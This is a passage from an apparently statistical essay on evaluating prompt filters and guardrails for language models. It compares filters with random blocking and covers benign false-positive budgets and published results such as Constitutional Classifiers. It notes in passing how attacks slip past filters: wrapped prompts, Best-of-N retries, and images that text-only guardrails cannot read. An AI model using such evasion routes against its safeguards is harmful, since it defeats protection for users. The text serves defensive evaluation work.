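By contrast, blocking more prompts cannot raise total harm on a fixed set of prompts with one recorded answer each, because a block never adds a harmful answer. This argument has four premises, and each can fail in a live service.

*The same prompts arrive at every threshold.* Traffic may grow after an operator installs a filter. If the mix of prompts stays the same, growth of more than 17% would cancel the drop from 27 harmful answers to 23. Dividing by the number of prompts submitted corrects for growth, but not for changes in what users send. Suppose users send the 100 harmful requests in plain form, which led to 5 harmful answers, before the filter is installed and wrap them afterward. Harmful answers would rise from 5 to 23, even though the filter blocks 35 of the wrapped prompts.

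*Each stricter setting blocks everything that the looser setting blocked.* Lowering the threshold on a fixed score guarantees this, but replacing the score does not. Suppose the old filter blocked 35 prompts and left 23 harmful answers. A new filter that blocked 50 prompts, only 2 of which would have led to harmful answers, would leave 25. Total harm would still be no higher than with no filter, because blocking prompts can only remove harmful answers.

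*Users do not resubmit blocked prompts.* Suppose each blocked user tries once more with a rewording that passes the filter and succeeds with probability s. Total harm becomes 23 + 35s, which exceeds 27 once s is above 4/35, or 11%. This threshold is the harm rate among the blocked prompts, so retries most easily cancel the benefit of a filter that blocks mostly failed attacks. Such a filter also raises the harm rate among admitted prompts.

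That calculation leaves out the users who retry after the model refuses them. If everyone who failed to get a harmful answer tries once more, with the same chance of success s in both cases, there are 23 + 77s harmful answers with the filter and 27 + 73s without it. The filter then reduces harmful answers for every s below 1. Resubmission makes a filter counterproductive only if users retry more often after a block than after a refusal, or if their retries are more likely to succeed.

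Luo and colleagues tested Best-of-N, an attack that tries many variants of a prompt until one works, on 200 harmful requests with no filter. The attack raised the success rate from 10% to 94% as judged by Llama Guard 3, and from 4% to 26% as judged by Qwen3-14B. The increase was large under both judges, though its size differed widely.

*Blocking one prompt does not change the answer to another.* This is true by construction in a test set of separate prompts. In a conversation, a blocked message may change the context for the next one, and the model may then answer a prompt it would have refused, or the reverse. An operator who trusts the filter may also put a more compliant model behind it. With Mistral, which gave 70 harmful answers to the same 100 prompts, a filter that blocks 35 prompts leaves at least 35 harmful answers, more than Llama gave with no filter.

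### Does the filter merely shrink its denominator?

A tempting explanation for the rising curve is that the admitted harm rate has a denominator that the filter itself reduces. Luo and colleagues mention this as a reason not to read too much into the curve, and it does explain how the rate can rise while total harm falls. It does not explain why the rate rises, because every filter that blocks 35 prompts shrinks the denominator from 100 to 65. The numerator depends on which 35 prompts the filter picks:

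| How the filter picks 35 prompts | Would-be harms blocked | Harmful answers remaining | Admitted harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the harmfulness score | 4 | 23 | 0.354 |
| At random (expected values) | 9.45 | 17.55 | 0.270 |
| By a score trained on which attacks succeed | 23 | 4 | 0.062 |

Random blocking reduces the numerator and denominator in the same proportion, so the expected rate doesn't change. The harmfulness score cut the denominator by 35% but the numerator by only 15%. For the score trained on success, Luo and colleagues report only the rate at the same fraction blocked, 0.062, which corresponds to 4 harmful answers among 65. With that score, the rate fell by more than three quarters with the same denominator.

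The harm rate among admitted prompts therefore rises only when the filter blocks prompts that are less harmful than average. This happened even between the 30th and 40th blocks, where total harm stayed at 23 and only the denominator changed. Ten prompts picked at random from the 70 still admitted would have included about three that would have caused harm, but the ten the filter blocked included none.

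The survey formula gives the same result. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) notes that the correlation ρ is zero on average when inclusion in the sample is truly random. In any one draw it will differ from zero, typically by about 0.1 for 100 prompts, so a single round of random blocking at 35% would usually move the admitted harm rate up or down by about 3 points. The harmfulness score's correlation of 0.257 is about two and a half times the typical random correlation.

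### An older case: accuracy within groups

Researchers found the same effect in image and text classifiers some years before anyone plotted it for prompt filters. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that abstain when their confidence is below a threshold, using five datasets in which a misleading cue usually appears with the correct label. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from other hair, and most of the blond people were women. Blond men were 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples, and the classifier tended to do worst on them.

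Average accuracy improved on all five datasets as the classifier abstained more, but accuracy on the worst group did not always improve. On CelebA it fell, which means the classifier was more likely to be wrong about members of that group when it was more confident. On three other datasets, which covered birds, chest X-rays and online comments, worst-group accuracy rose over some ranges of coverage and fell over others. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, it rose slowly, from 65% when the classifier answered everything to 75% when it answered half. Accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95% over the same range.

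Jones and colleagues explain the difference using the margin of each prediction, which is the classifier's confidence if the prediction is correct and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. A confident mistake therefore has a large negative margin. Raising the threshold to τ removes every prediction with a margin between −τ and τ, so accuracy on the rest depends on how many correct predictions have margins above τ compared with how many wrong ones have margins below −τ.

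Their theorem covers margin distributions that are symmetric about their mean and "left-log-concave", which means that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave up to the mean. Each equal step left from the mean then removes at least as large a share of the remaining probability as the step before. The normal distribution has this property. For such distributions, if the classifier is right at least half the time when it answers every case (full coverage), its accuracy never falls as the threshold rises, and if it is right less than half the time, its accuracy never rises.

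The proof uses the fact that when accuracy is below one half, the centre of the distribution is negative, so the correct answers beyond τ lie further from it than the wrong answers beyond −τ. Raising the threshold therefore removes a larger share of the remaining correct answers than of the remaining wrong ones.

For a small example, take two groups of equal size whose margins are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The weak group has a mean margin of −0.5 and the strong group a mean of 1.5. Both the weak group and the combined population satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but they are on opposite sides of the 50% line:

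| Threshold τ | Cases answered | Accuracy, weak group | Accuracy, both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30.9% | 62.1% |
| 1 | 54% | 17.8% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 19% | 8.5% | 82.4% |

Someone who checked only the last column would conclude that abstaining helps.

Sahoo and colleagues' results for bird photographs partly fit the theorem. They used models that match a picture to short descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird", and tried several measures of confidence without changing the predictions. When confidence was measured by the gap between the two highest class scores, one model's error rate in its worst group rose from 73.0% when it answered about 90% of the images to 76.7% at about 80% and 78.6% at about 70%. Its error rate over all images fell from 37.2% to 34.7% over the same range. With more detailed descriptions, the worst-group error was below one half and fell as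 the model abstained more.

Using the highest class score alone as the confidence measure gave the opposite result on the same predictions. Worst-group error was again above 50%, but it fell slightly, from 68.9% to 67.2%. The 50% line is thus a poor guide when the confidence measure does not produce the kind of margins the theorem assumes. Sahoo and colleagues do not compare their figures with the theorem, and they report the error of whichever group is worst at each threshold, which may not be the same group throughout.

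The 50% line does not apply to prompt filters either. If "correct" means that a prompt gets no harmful answer, Llama was correct on 73 of the 100 wrapped prompts. Under the theorem's assumptions, blocking the most suspicious prompts should then have lowered the harm rate among admitted prompts. Instead, the rate rose at every step, so the filter's scores do not satisfy those assumptions. A filter can raise the harm rate among admitted prompts from any starting rate between 0 and 1.

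One lemma in the proof does carry over, because it doesn't assume symmetry. Accuracy improves at a given threshold when the classifier drops a larger share of its remaining wrong answers than of its remaining right ones. This is the local condition from the table of newly blocked prompts, expressed in shares. Between the 40th and 50th blocks, the filter removed 9% of the successful attacks it was still admitting (2 of 23) and 22% of the failed ones (8 of 37), so the harm rate rose.

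Jones and colleagues also tested a remedy, retraining the classifiers to minimize the loss on whichever group had the highest loss. This made accuracy at full coverage much more equal across groups, and worst-group accuracy then improved consistently as the classifiers abstained more. The method requires a group label for each training example, and these labels are often missing.

*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) later made the absence of this effect a formal requirement, called "monotonic selective risk", for models that predict a number. As the model abstains more, the mean squared error must not increase in any subgroup. The equivalent for a prompt filter is that the admitted harm rate must not rise for any type of prompt as the filter gets stricter. To check this, an operator would need a separate curve for each type, since a pooled curve can fall while the curve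 for wrapped harmful prompts rises.

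## Why random blocking is the comparison

Random blocking removes as many prompts as the filter but picks them without using their scores. The prompts, the recorded answers and the judge's labels stay the same. Apart from chance, any difference in harm between the two therefore comes from how the score ranks the prompts.

### The expected curves

Suppose H of N prompts would lead to a harmful answer, and an evaluator blocks n of the N, with every set of n equally likely. Each prompt gets through with probability (N − n)/N. Adding up this probability over the H would-be harms gives

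expected total harm = H × (N − n)/N = H × (1 − n/N).

If n of N prompts are blocked at random and H of the N are harmful, the expected number of harmful prompts admitted falls in a straight line from H when nothing is blocked to zero when everything is blocked. The number of prompts admitted is always N − n, so dividing by it gives an expected admitted harm rate of H/N, the base harm rate, for every n below N.

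The proof also covers a filter that blocks each prompt independently with the same probability. The number of admitted prompts varies, but all sets of a given size are still equally likely, so the expected rate is H/N given that at least one prompt gets through.

Both lines are standard baselines in selective classification. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses the flat one. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) uses the sloping one for speech recognition and translation, where a system can hand its least certain outputs to a human who corrects them. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) uses both and explains the difference: random rejection lowers the total error only because someone else gets the rejected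 cases right. Random blocking likewise lowers total harm, because a blocked prompt produces no harmful answer.

The two plots always agree on whether a filter is better or worse than random. The condition for a rise in the admitted harm rate was (H − h)/(N − n) > H/N, with h the number of would-be harms blocked. Multiplying both sides by N − n gives

H − h > H × (1 − n/N),

which means that the filter's total harm is above the random line. On the plot of total harm, the admitted harm rate is the steepness of a line from the filter's point to the bottom right corner, where everything is blocked. A point above the random line has a steeper path to that corner.

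With 35 prompts blocked, the filter yields 23 harmful answers, 5.45 more than the random average of 17.55. This excess equals the 65 admitted prompts times the 8.4-point rise in their harm rate. Because the excess depends on how many prompts are admitted, a filter can look much worse on the plot of harm rate than on the plot of total harm. For example, if a filter admitted only two prompts and both led to harmful answers, its admitted harm rate would be 100%, but its total harm would be only about 1.5 answers above the random line.

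### What chance alone would produce

A single random draw will usually miss the average. The number of would-be harms in a random set of n prompts follows the hypergeometric distribution, because the prompts are drawn without replacement. If r is the base harm rate and N is the total number of prompts, the mean is nr and the variance is n r (1 − r)(N − n)/(N − 1). For 35 prompts out of 100 with r = 0.27, the mean is 9.45 and the variance is 4.53, so the standard deviation is about 2.1.

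The filter removed 4 would-be harms, about 2.6 standard deviations below the mean for random blocking. Random blocking would remove 4 or fewer in 0.8% of draws. The table applies the same calculation to the other published thresholds. Each range leaves out at most 2.5% of random draws at each end.

| Prompts blocked | Harmful answers left by the filter | Average left by random blocking | Range for random blocking | Filter's admitted harm rate | Range for random blocking |
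|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 24.3 | 22–27 | 0.289 | 0.244–0.300 |
| 20 | 24 | 21.6 | 18–25 | 0.300 | 0.225–0.313 |
| 30 | 23 | 18.9 | 15–23 | 0.329 | 0.214–0.329 |
| 35 | 23 | 17.55 | 13–22 | 0.354 | 0.200–0.338 |
| 40 | 23 | 16.2 | 12–20 | 0.383 | 0.200–0.333 |
| 50 | 21 | 13.5 | 9–18 | 0.420 | 0.180–0.360 |
| 67 | 19 | 8.9 | 5–13 | 0.576 | 0.152–0.394 |

Up to 30 blocked prompts, the filter's results stay within the range that random blocking could produce, so the first part of the rising curve is weak evidence on its own. From 35 blocked prompts onwards, the results fall outside that range. The range for the admitted harm rate also widens as the filter gets stricter, because fewer prompts remain. With half the prompts blocked, an admitted harm rate of 0.36 would not be unusual under random blocking.

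The rows are not independent tests, since each includes all the blocks in the rows above it. An evaluator who picked the most striking row would overstate the evidence. Luo and colleagues used only benign prompts to set the threshold for the row with 35 blocked, so they didn't choose it for its result.

Outcome AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. For 27 successes and 73 failures in random order, it has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.065, so the observed 0.220 is more than four standard deviations below the mean. When Luo and colleagues relabelled the answers with Qwen3, which labelled only 14 as successes, the outcome AUROC was still 0.220. With fewer successes the standard deviation rises to about 0.084, but the result is still more than three standard deviations below the mean.

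### The best and worst orders

The best possible filter blocks every prompt that would get a harmful answer before it blocks any others. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, call a score that ranks inputs this way optimal in hindsight, because building it requires knowing the outcomes. In their example, a classifier that is wrong on 29% of inputs would make no errors on the rest if it rejected exactly those inputs. In the running example, the best filter leaves no harmful answers once it has blocked 27 prompts.

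The worst filter blocks all 73 prompts that lead to harmless answers before it blocks any of the 27 that lead to harmful ones. When it has blocked 35 prompts, its admitted harm rate is 27/65, or 0.415. When it has blocked 73, every admitted prompt leads to harm.

At that fraction blocked, the possible rates therefore range from 0 to 0.415, and random blocking averages 0.270. The harmfulness score gives 0.354, which is 58% of the way from the random average to the worst possible rate. At the other thresholds in the table, it is between 44% and 63% of the way.

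Malinin and Gales turn this into a single number, the prediction rejection ratio. They divide the area between the score's curve and the random line on the plot of total error by the area between the best curve and the random line. The ratio is 1 for the best order and 0 for a random one. They call a score with a negative ratio "perverse", because it is higher for correct outputs than for wrong ones. For a yes-or-no harm label, the ratio simplifies to 2A − 1, where A is the outcome AUROC, so the running example has a ratio of −0.56. In one set of their speech and translation tests, the ratios ranged from −0.02 to 0.76.

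Even the best possible curve can be close to the random line. In the translation tests, most sentences had some error and no small group contained most of it, so even a perfect ordering of the sentences did little better than a random one. An evaluator who scores harm by severity could get the same result if most answers were mildly harmful. A filter that barely beat random blocking might then be close to the best possible.

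### Other baselines

The model gives 27 harmful answers with no filter, and even random blocking usually lowers that number. Comparing a filter's total harm with 27 therefore shows how much harm the filter prevented, but not whether its score helped. On the plot of admitted harm rates, however, the level is 0.27 both with no filter and with random blocking, so a filter whose rate is above 0.27 is also worse than random blocking would be on average.

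The unfiltered run also shows how much of the safety comes from the target model. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests guardrails, another name for such filters, on models that accept text and images. One model refused most harmful requests without help, and only 3% of the plain text requests succeeded. A guardrail that blocked all 100 of them could therefore prevent only about three harmful answers. With another model, the researchers presented harmful requests as images, which a text-only guardrail could not read. The guardrail blocked none of the 100, but the model refused 91. Anyone who counted the filtered service's refusals without separating the guardrail's blocks from the model's own refusals would have credited the guardrail with all 91.

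Comparing a filter with a perfect one shows how much harm it still lets through, but not whether its score is useful. Compared with a perfect filter that also blocks 35 prompts, the harmfulness score leaves 23 more harmful answers, and random blocking leaves 17.55 more on average. An evaluator who saw only the first number might think the score was weak but helpful, when it does worse than random blocking.

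Comparing two detectors with each other, as an operator choosing between products naturally would, doesn't show whether both are worse than random blocking. Luo and colleagues tested two other scores taken from the target model's attention, one with rare tokens inserted into the prompt and one with nothing inserted. With half the prompts blocked, their admitted harm rates were 0.42 and 0.44, or 21 and 22 harmful answers. The main score left 21. The choice among the three hardly seems to matter when they are compared only with one another, but all three did worse than random blocking, which would leave 13.5 harmful answers on average.

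Jones and colleagues use a different random baseline, which they call the group-agnostic reference. At each threshold, it keeps the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions as the real classifier, but picks them at random from all the correct and all the incorrect ones. When the filter blocks 35 prompts, this reference would randomly admit 23 of the 27 would-be harms and 42 of the 73 failed attacks. Its admitted harm rate is 0.354 by construction, the same as the filter's, so comparing the two cannot show whether the score ranks would-be harms above failed attacks.

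The reference can reveal whether the filter performs worse on one type of prompt than its overall record would predict. Suppose one type of wrapper accounts for 20 of the prompts, 10 of which would succeed. The reference would admit about 8.5 of the successes and 5.8 of the failures, a harm rate of roughly 60%. If the filter's own rate for that wrapper were 80%, it would be performing worse on that wrapper than the overall counts explain. Jones and colleagues also built a "Robin Hood" reference as an optimistic limit. It assigns the correct predictions to the worst-off group first and the errors to the best-off group first. Both references require the true labels, and the Robin Hood one also requires the groups, so neither could be used to filter new prompts.

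### Reading a flat curve

Luo and colleagues also tried Llama Guard's verdict on each prompt as a filter. The admitted harm rate stayed between 0.264 and 0.270, and the outcome AUROC was 0.507. The harm rate differed from the base rate by at most 0.006, which is less than one standard deviation of random blocking once a filter has blocked two or more prompts. On these 100 prompts, there is no sign that Llama Guard blocks successful attacks more or less often than failed ones.

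A flat curve still means less total harm. With 35 prompts blocked, a rate in that range leaves 17 or 18 harmful answers, while the harmfulness score leaves 23. When two filters block the same fraction of prompts, one that cannot distinguish successful attacks from failed ones prevents more harm than one that ranks them in the wrong order.

Llama Guard can be good at detecting harmful requests and still have a flat curve here. Luo and colleagues found that it separates harmful requests from benign ones well, but this test set doesn't measure that ability because all 100 prompts are harmful requests. Suppose we added 100 benign prompts that never lead to harm, and the filter blocked a random half of the harmful requests and none of the benign ones. The expected admitted harm rate would fall from 27/200, or 13.5%, to 13.5/150, or 9%.

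Several kinds of score can produce a flat curve. A score may vary from prompt to prompt without any relation to the outcome. It may also have many ties, in which case a filter that breaks ties at random is blocking at random within each tied group. In the extreme case, every prompt gets the same score. Zhang and colleagues found a similar extreme with their text-only guardrails, which blocked none of 300 image inputs, whether harmful, benign but suspicious-looking, or ordinary. They describe this as blindness rather than inaccuracy, because the images never reached the guardrail. A score may also rank attacks correctly for one type of wrapper and wrongly for another, so that the two effects cancel out. The distribution of scores and a separate curve for each wrapper would help to tell these cases apart.

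An outcome AUROC near 0.5 doesn't guarantee a flat curve, since a score can do better than random blocking at some thresholds and worse at others. Whether the curve is flat also depends on the test set. On 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, 133 attacks succeeded. Llama Guard's outcome AUROC was 0.625, about four standard deviations above chance, so the same classifier carried some information about success on those prompts.

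### A rule nobody would deploy

One objection is that no operator would choose random blocking, because it would turn away 35% of benign users to block 35% of the attacks. The filter turned away only 5.7% of benign users, and it does better than random blocking when both turn away that share. Beating random blocking would be a very low bar for a product, and losing to it when both block the same fraction of attacks doesn't mean the operator should remove the filter, which still cut the harmful answers from 27 to 23.

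Random blocking gives the level of harm an evaluator should expect when the score has no relation to the outcome, like the 0.5 baseline for AUROC. Without that baseline, the drop from 27 to 23 looks like a modest success for the score, although blocking 35 prompts at random would usually have prevented more than twice as many harms.

The zero point also separates a score with no information about which attacks succeed from one that tends to rank successful attacks below failed ones. The harmfulness score is the second kind. If an evaluator blocked the 50 lowest-scoring prompts instead of the highest-scoring ones, only 6 harmful answers would remain, compared with an average of 13.5 under random blocking. An operator could not use this reversed order on live traffic, because benign prompts tend to get low scores too.

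## Equal fraction blocked or equal benign false positives

When random blocking and the filter each block 35 of the 100 wrapped harmful prompts, random blocking stops 9.45 harmful answers on average and the filter stops 4. But random blocking would also turn away 35% of legitimate users, while the filter turns away 5.7%. If random blocking turned away only 5.7% of legitimate users, it would block 5.7% of all prompts and stop 0.057 × 27 = 1.54 harmful answers on average. Luo and colleagues point out that the filter stops about 2.6 times as many.

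| Setting of the filter | Harmful answers the filter stops | Random, same fraction blocked | Random, same benign false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 of 100 blocked, 5.7% of benign prompts | 4 | 9.45 | 1.54 |
| 67 of 100 blocked, 11.1% of benign prompts | 8 | 18.09 | 3.00 |

At both thresholds, the filter does worse than random blocking in one column and better in the other. The filter's decisions are the same in both columns, and only the fraction of prompts blocked at random changes.

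The result reverses because successful attacks tend to look more suspicious than benign prompts but less suspicious than failed attacks. At the looser threshold, the filter blocks 42.5% of failed attacks, 14.8% of successful ones and 5.7% of benign prompts. Matching on the fraction blocked in an all-harmful test set compares the 14.8% with the 35% blocked across that set, which is higher because it includes the failed attacks. Matching on benign false positives compares the 14.8% with 5.7%.

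The win over random blocking is less certain than the loss. If we take 5.7% as exact, random blocking would stop 4 or more of the 27 successful attacks in about 6.5% of draws. The evidence is stronger at the stricter threshold, where random blocking would stop 8 or more in 0.7% of draws.

### From a benign budget to a threshold

An operator who will accept blocking 5% of benign prompts has to turn that limit into a score threshold. Luo and colleagues do this using only benign prompts. They score m benign calibration prompts and set the threshold at the 1 − α quantile of those scores, where α is the fraction of benign prompts the operator will accept blocking. The filter then blocks any prompt that scores above the threshold.

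The threshold was set on half of 774 held-out safe prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts with safety labels, and checked on the other half. A 5% false-positive budget leaves about 19 of the 387 calibration prompts above the threshold. In the other half, 22 prompts (5.7%) were above it. With a 10% budget, 43 prompts (11.1%) were.

Some of that gap is sampling error. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits it: with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of benign traffic above any threshold differs from the share in the sample by at most

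√(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

For m = 387 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 6.9 percentage points, so a nominal false positive rate of 5% is only guaranteed to be at most 11.9%. The bound is loose because it covers every possible threshold at once. At one chosen threshold, the typical error is about √(α(1 − α)/m), or 1.1 points here. The achieved rate of 5.7% is 0.7 points above nominal, which is within that error.

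Small budgets require far more data. An operator needs about 100,000 benign prompts to hold a 0.1% budget to within a typical error of 0.01 percentage points. In a sample of 387, 0.1% is less than half a prompt, so the threshold ends up at or near the highest score in the sample.

Luo and colleagues also tried nominal rates of 0.1% and 1%. Both thresholds were above the score of every prompt in their test set, so the filter blocked nothing. They attribute this to scores being on a different scale for BeaverTails than for JailbreakBench, the source of the test requests. When they calibrated on benign prompts from the test set instead, the filter blocked some prompts at these rates, and the overall pattern was the same.

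The difference in scale is a case of benign shift, in which the benign prompts that arrive differ from those used for calibration. Let γ be the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the shares of the two benign populations that score below the threshold. The guarantee then becomes

benign false-positive rate ≤ α + sampling error + γ.

More calibration data reduces the sampling error but leaves γ unchanged. An operator can estimate γ only with benign prompts from the new traffic.

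Distribution shift can also make a filter too lenient. With 500 safe calibration prompts and a nominal benign false positive rate of 1%, Luo and colleagues measured a rate of 1.2% on similar prompts. On WildJailbreak the rate fell to 0.2%, which would have looked fine to an operator who monitored only false positives, but the filter caught only 3% of the harmful prompts. A threshold chosen with labels from WildJailbreak would have caught 25%.

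Two filters with the same nominal budget can therefore block different shares of benign prompts. *NormDetect* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-generated web text, reports a similar case. A rival detector, Fast-DetectGPT, reached its expected recall but flagged 21 of 7,521 human-written documents, 2.8 times the rate it was calibrated for. When NormDetect's threshold was loosened until it also flagged 21 human-written documents, it caught 61.2% of the machine-generated texts, against 60.3% for Fast-DetectGPT. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance. *NormDetect* chose the looser threshold using the evaluation data, so the comparison is a diagnostic, and no one could have set that threshold beforehand.

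Comparing filters at their default settings equalizes neither the fraction of prompts blocked nor the rate of benign false positives. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tests ten public filters on 935 prompts they should refuse and 510 they should allow. The Llama Guard models allowed 97 to 99% of the benign prompts but caught only 4.5 to 21.8% of the harmful ones. We can't tell from these results whether a filter has a poor score or just a high threshold. Young ranks the filters by accuracy, which also depends on the mix of prompts. A filter that blocked everything would be 65% accurate on this test set, and one that blocked nothing would be 99% accurate on traffic that is 1% harmful.

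### Adding benign prompts to the example

Public services also receive benign prompts, so Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison after adding their 100 wrapped benign prompts to the 100 wrapped harmful ones. At the 5% setting, the admitted harm rate exceeded that of random blocking by 8.4 points on the harmful prompts alone and by 0.7 points on the combined set.

If no benign prompt leads to harm, the base harm rate falls to 27/200, or 13.5%. If the filter blocks 3 of the benign prompts, 23 harmful answers remain among 162 admitted prompts, a rate of 14.2%, which gives the published excess of 0.7 percentage points. If it blocked benign prompts at the 5.7% rate measured on BeaverTails, the excess would be 0.9. The wrapped benign prompts therefore seem to have scored slightly lower than the BeaverTails ones, though a difference of three prompts is weak evidence.

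With more benign prompts, the excess becomes negative. The admitted harm rate rises when harm recall is below the fraction blocked, and the fraction blocked is now an average over harmful and benign prompts. Let F be the share of harmful prompts blocked, s the harm recall, q the benign false-positive rate and u the number of benign prompts per harmful prompt. The rate rises when

s < (F + qu)/(1 + u).

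If s is greater than q, this rearranges to

u < (F − s)/(s − q).

With F = 0.35, s = 4/27 and q = 0.057, the right-hand side is 2.21. The admitted harm rate therefore rises only if the traffic contains fewer than about 221 benign prompts per 100 harmful ones, so that more than 31% of it is harmful. At the stricter threshold, the break-even point is about 202 benign prompts per 100 harmful ones.

The table shows the same filter on five mixes. In every row it blocks 35 harmful prompts and 5.7% of the benign ones, and stops 4 harmful answers.

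| Benign prompts per 100 harmful | Fraction blocked | Harmful answers random blocking stops at that fraction | Base harm rate | Admitted harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0% | 9.45 | 27.0% | 35.4% |
| 100 | 20.4% | 5.49 | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| 221 | 14.8% | 4.00 | 8.41% | 8.41% |
| 900 | 8.6% | 2.33 | 2.70% | 2.52% |
| 9,900 | 6.0% | 1.62 | 0.270% | 0.245% |

As the share of benign prompts rises, the fraction blocked approaches the benign false-positive rate. Comparing a filter with random blocking at an equal fraction blocked then becomes almost the same as comparing them at an equal benign false-positive rate. The two comparisons conflict on the original test set only because it has a much higher share of harmful prompts than ordinary traffic.

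The break-even is a rough estimate because s is based on 4 prompts out of 27. If the filter had stopped 6 successful attacks among its 35 blocks, the break-even would have been 77 benign prompts per 100 harmful ones. If it had stopped 2, the break-even would have been about 1,600. If it had stopped only 1, harm recall would have been 3.7%, below the benign false-positive rate, and the admitted harm rate would have risen at every mix of benign and harmful prompts. The benign false-positive rate also affects the break-even, but less. A rate of 3% instead of 5.7% would give a break-even of 171.

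Adding benign prompts to the test set doesn't change the filter's decision on any harmful prompt. A reviewer who sees only suspected attacks should still use the 35% rate among harmful prompts, even if the service's overall rate falls.

### A stream that is 1% harmful

In an example stream of 10,000 prompts, 100 are the wrapped harmful prompts and 9,900 are benign. The filter blocks 35 harmful prompts and about 564 benign ones, together 6.0% of the stream. This lowers the admitted harm rate from 0.270% to 0.245% and stops about 4 harmful answers. Random blocking would stop 1.62 at an equal fraction blocked and 1.54 at an equal benign false-positive rate, so the filter stops about 2.5 times as many in the first comparison and 2.6 times as many in the second.

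Of the 599 prompts this filter blocks, 564 are benign and 35 are harmful. Blocking prevents a harmful answer for 4 of the 35, so the filter blocks 141 benign prompts for each harmful answer it prevents.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, studies the same difficulty in tools that predict whether a defendant will be arrested for a violent offence before trial. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the rate at which it falls on true cases divided by the rate at which it falls on everyone else. If a share π of people are true cases, then for at least a share α of the flags to be correct,

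likelihood ratio ≥ α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π.

When 1% of prompts are harmful, a filter must block harmful prompts at 99 or more times the rate of benign ones for half of its blocks to be correct. This filter blocks 35% of harmful prompts and 5.7% of benign ones, a ratio of about 6. To reach 99 while still blocking 35% of harmful prompts, it could block at most 0.35% of benign ones.

Pollanen also proves that rescaling a score without changing its order does not change the likelihood ratio at the corresponding threshold. Converting the filter's scores into calibrated probabilities would therefore not reduce the number of benign users it blocks for a given harm recall.

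In a stream like this, the judge's mistakes on benign prompts can swamp the result. If the judge wrongly labels 1% of the answers to admitted benign prompts as harmful, it adds about 93 false harms to the 23 real ones. An evaluator can avoid much of this by measuring harm recall on a set of attacks, measuring the benign false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, and combining them:

admitted harm rate = πr(1 − s) / (π(1 − F) + (1 − π)(1 − q)),

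where π is now the harmful share of the traffic and r the share of harmful prompts that would get a harmful answer. The formula assumes that no benign prompt leads to harm and that the attacks in the test set resemble those that users send.

### Benign budgets in deployed filters

Developers who deploy filters use much smaller budgets than 5 or 10%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic that checks prompts and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The prototype resisted attacks well but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version with the same scope refused about 1.74%.

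For a later version, limited to chemical weapons, they stated three limits on false positives in advance. Of the threshold combinations they tried for the two classifiers, they kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. The false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT logs, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusals. On single-turn WildChat prompts, the rate could be at most 5%.

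On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic describes as not statistically significant. It also cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%, stopping at least 94% of the attacks that would have worked. Random blocking that refused 0.38% of benign prompts would have stopped 0.38% of those attacks. The classifiers therefore stopped roughly 250 times as many attacks as random blocking, compared with 2.6 times in the running example. The exact multiple means little because the refusal figure is so uncertain and the effect on chemistry questions was larger than on general conversation.

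In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report on four systems, including their own version of the earlier design. They measured robustness by paying people to attack each system. They classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Setting on WildChat | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries |
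|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.1% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.1% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Cheap first stage, stronger second stage | 0.1% for the second stage alone | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe on the model's activations, then a classifier | not stated for the final system | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The last refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. The classifiers ran in a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without acting on it. All four rates count refusals among all queries, including harmful ones. If nearly all the traffic is benign, the benign false-positive rates can be at most slightly higher than these refusal rates.

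The same nominal budget on WildChat again led to unequal refusal rates in production, which differed by a factor of two. The whole-exchange classifier can still be compared with the older design without matching, because it refused less and had a lower rate of vulnerabilities. Choosing between the last two rows is harder because the final system is more robust but refuses more. An evaluator would need to adjust one of the thresholds until the refusal rates matched. The robustness figures are also based on few vulnerabilities (13, 2, 5 and 1).

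The earlier 0.38% and the 0.05% from Cunningham and colleagues measure different things. The first is an increase in refusals, in percentage points, over a sample of conversations, and the second is a share of queries. Cunningham and colleagues still compare the two, and Anthropic likewise describes the new system's refusal rate as much lower. The drop from 0.073% to 0.050% within the 2026 paper is a closer comparison, and it is much smaller.

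In a two-stage system, the budget applies to the final decision. The probe in the last row escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, but users notice nothing unless that classifier also flags the query. The first stage can therefore have a false-positive rate that would be too high for a filter that blocked on its own.

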